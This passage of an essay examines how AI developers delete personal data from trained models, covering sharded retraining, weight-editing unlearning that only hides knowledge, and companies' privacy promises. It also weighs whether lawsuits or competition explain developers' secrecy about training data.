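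Retraining without the episode solves this but is expensive. Bourtoule and colleagues proposed a cheaper method in 2021. The developer splits the data into, say, 20 parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. If one speaker asks for deletion, only the model trained on her part needs retraining, at about a twentieth of the cost. But if the 26 speakers in the podcast example all ask at once, and each one's episodes are in a single randomly chosen part, about 15 of the 20 models need retraining. If the developer had scattered their 340 episodes at random, all 20 would almost certainly need it. Grouping episodes by speaker requires a record of who speaks in them. Each model also learns from only a twentieth of the data, which usually makes it worse, so the method is unattractive for large models.

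Other methods adjust the finished weights until the model stops reproducing the unwanted material. Shen and colleagues note that this gives no guarantee about what the model will produce. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues tested several such methods on language models in 2024. The models that were still useful for other tasks kept about 21% of the knowledge they were supposed to lose. When the researchers stored the weights less precisely, a common way to make models cheaper to run, the figure rose to 83%, because the methods had mostly hidden the knowledge rather than removed it.

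Outputs are a poor test of deletion. A model can retain a passage without ever repeating it, and it can produce a sentence that was never in its training data by joining fragments of other text.

Companies' promises reflect these limits. OpenAI's users can ask it to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's *responses*, which it can do with a filter, without changing the model's weights. Anthropic has a page for privacy requests about its training data, but it warned in an archived privacy policy that these rights "are limited" and that it might decline a request. Clarifai could promise more because it deleted whole models.

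Replacing old models gradually helps because a developer can leave deleted files out of the next model's training data. GPT-6 Astra is a new model rather than a modified version of an earlier one, but OpenAI trained it partly on text that GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 had generated. Something those models learned from a deleted chat could therefore in principle reach it. To trace that, a developer would need a record of which model wrote each piece of synthetic data and what data that model was trained on.

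### Fear of lawsuits or fear of competitors?

Developers used to disclose more about their training data. In 2020 OpenAI listed the datasets behind GPT-3 and the share of each. In February 2023 Meta did the same for its first Llama model, including Books3. When authors sued Meta that July, they cited this list as evidence. Eleven days later Meta released Llama 2 and described its training data only as "a new mix of data from publicly available sources".

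The timing doesn't prove that Meta disclosed less about Llama 2's training data on a lawyer's advice, though it is easy to see why a lawyer would have advised it. Meta had been preparing Llama 2 for months before it was sued. OpenAI had already stopped describing its data when it released GPT-4 in March 2023, citing competition and safety. It also had a legal reason, because programmers had sued it over the coding assistant Copilot four months earlier.

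Wan and colleagues think that copyright suits discourage openness about data, but that differences between companies are too large for such shared pressures to explain. Their scores for computing power allow a rough test of whether fear of lawsuits is the main reason for secrecy. If it were, companies should be noticeably more secretive about data than about computing, because nobody brings a privacy suit over how many chips a company used, though competitors would like to know. The combined score for acquiring and describing data is about 26% of the maximum, roughly the same as the score for computing. The questions may not be equally demanding, but the similarity fits competition better than fear of lawsuits.

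Comparing companies suggests the same thing. DeepSeek and Alibaba, which are Chinese and less exposed to American class actions, scored below average on data acquisition. IBM faced an Illinois class action in 2020 over a dataset of about a million photographs from the website Flickr, and later earned every available point on data. xAI sued to block AB 2013, arguing that it would give competitors "a roadmap". That argument is stronger in court than fear of being sued, so it may not be xAI's only reason.

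Timing and scores also can't show what developers record internally. A company may keep an excellent log but publish only two vague paragraphs, or complete every box without knowing where half its files came from. Interviews with data engineers and company lawyers, like those done about breach reports, would be better evidence. The most valuable effect of lawsuits may be that developers decide not to collect some datasets for fear of being sued, but no one can observe those datasets.

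A lawsuit can also force a company to disclose more than it would have published. *Generative AI Training and Copyright Law* (Stober and Dornis, 2025) recounts that Suno, defending itself against the record labels in August 2024, told the court that its training data included "essentially all music files of reasonable quality" on the open internet. Suno could be frank because it was arguing that the copying was fair use. A company accused of taking voiceprints without consent has no equivalent defence, so it has much less reason to admit whose voices it used.
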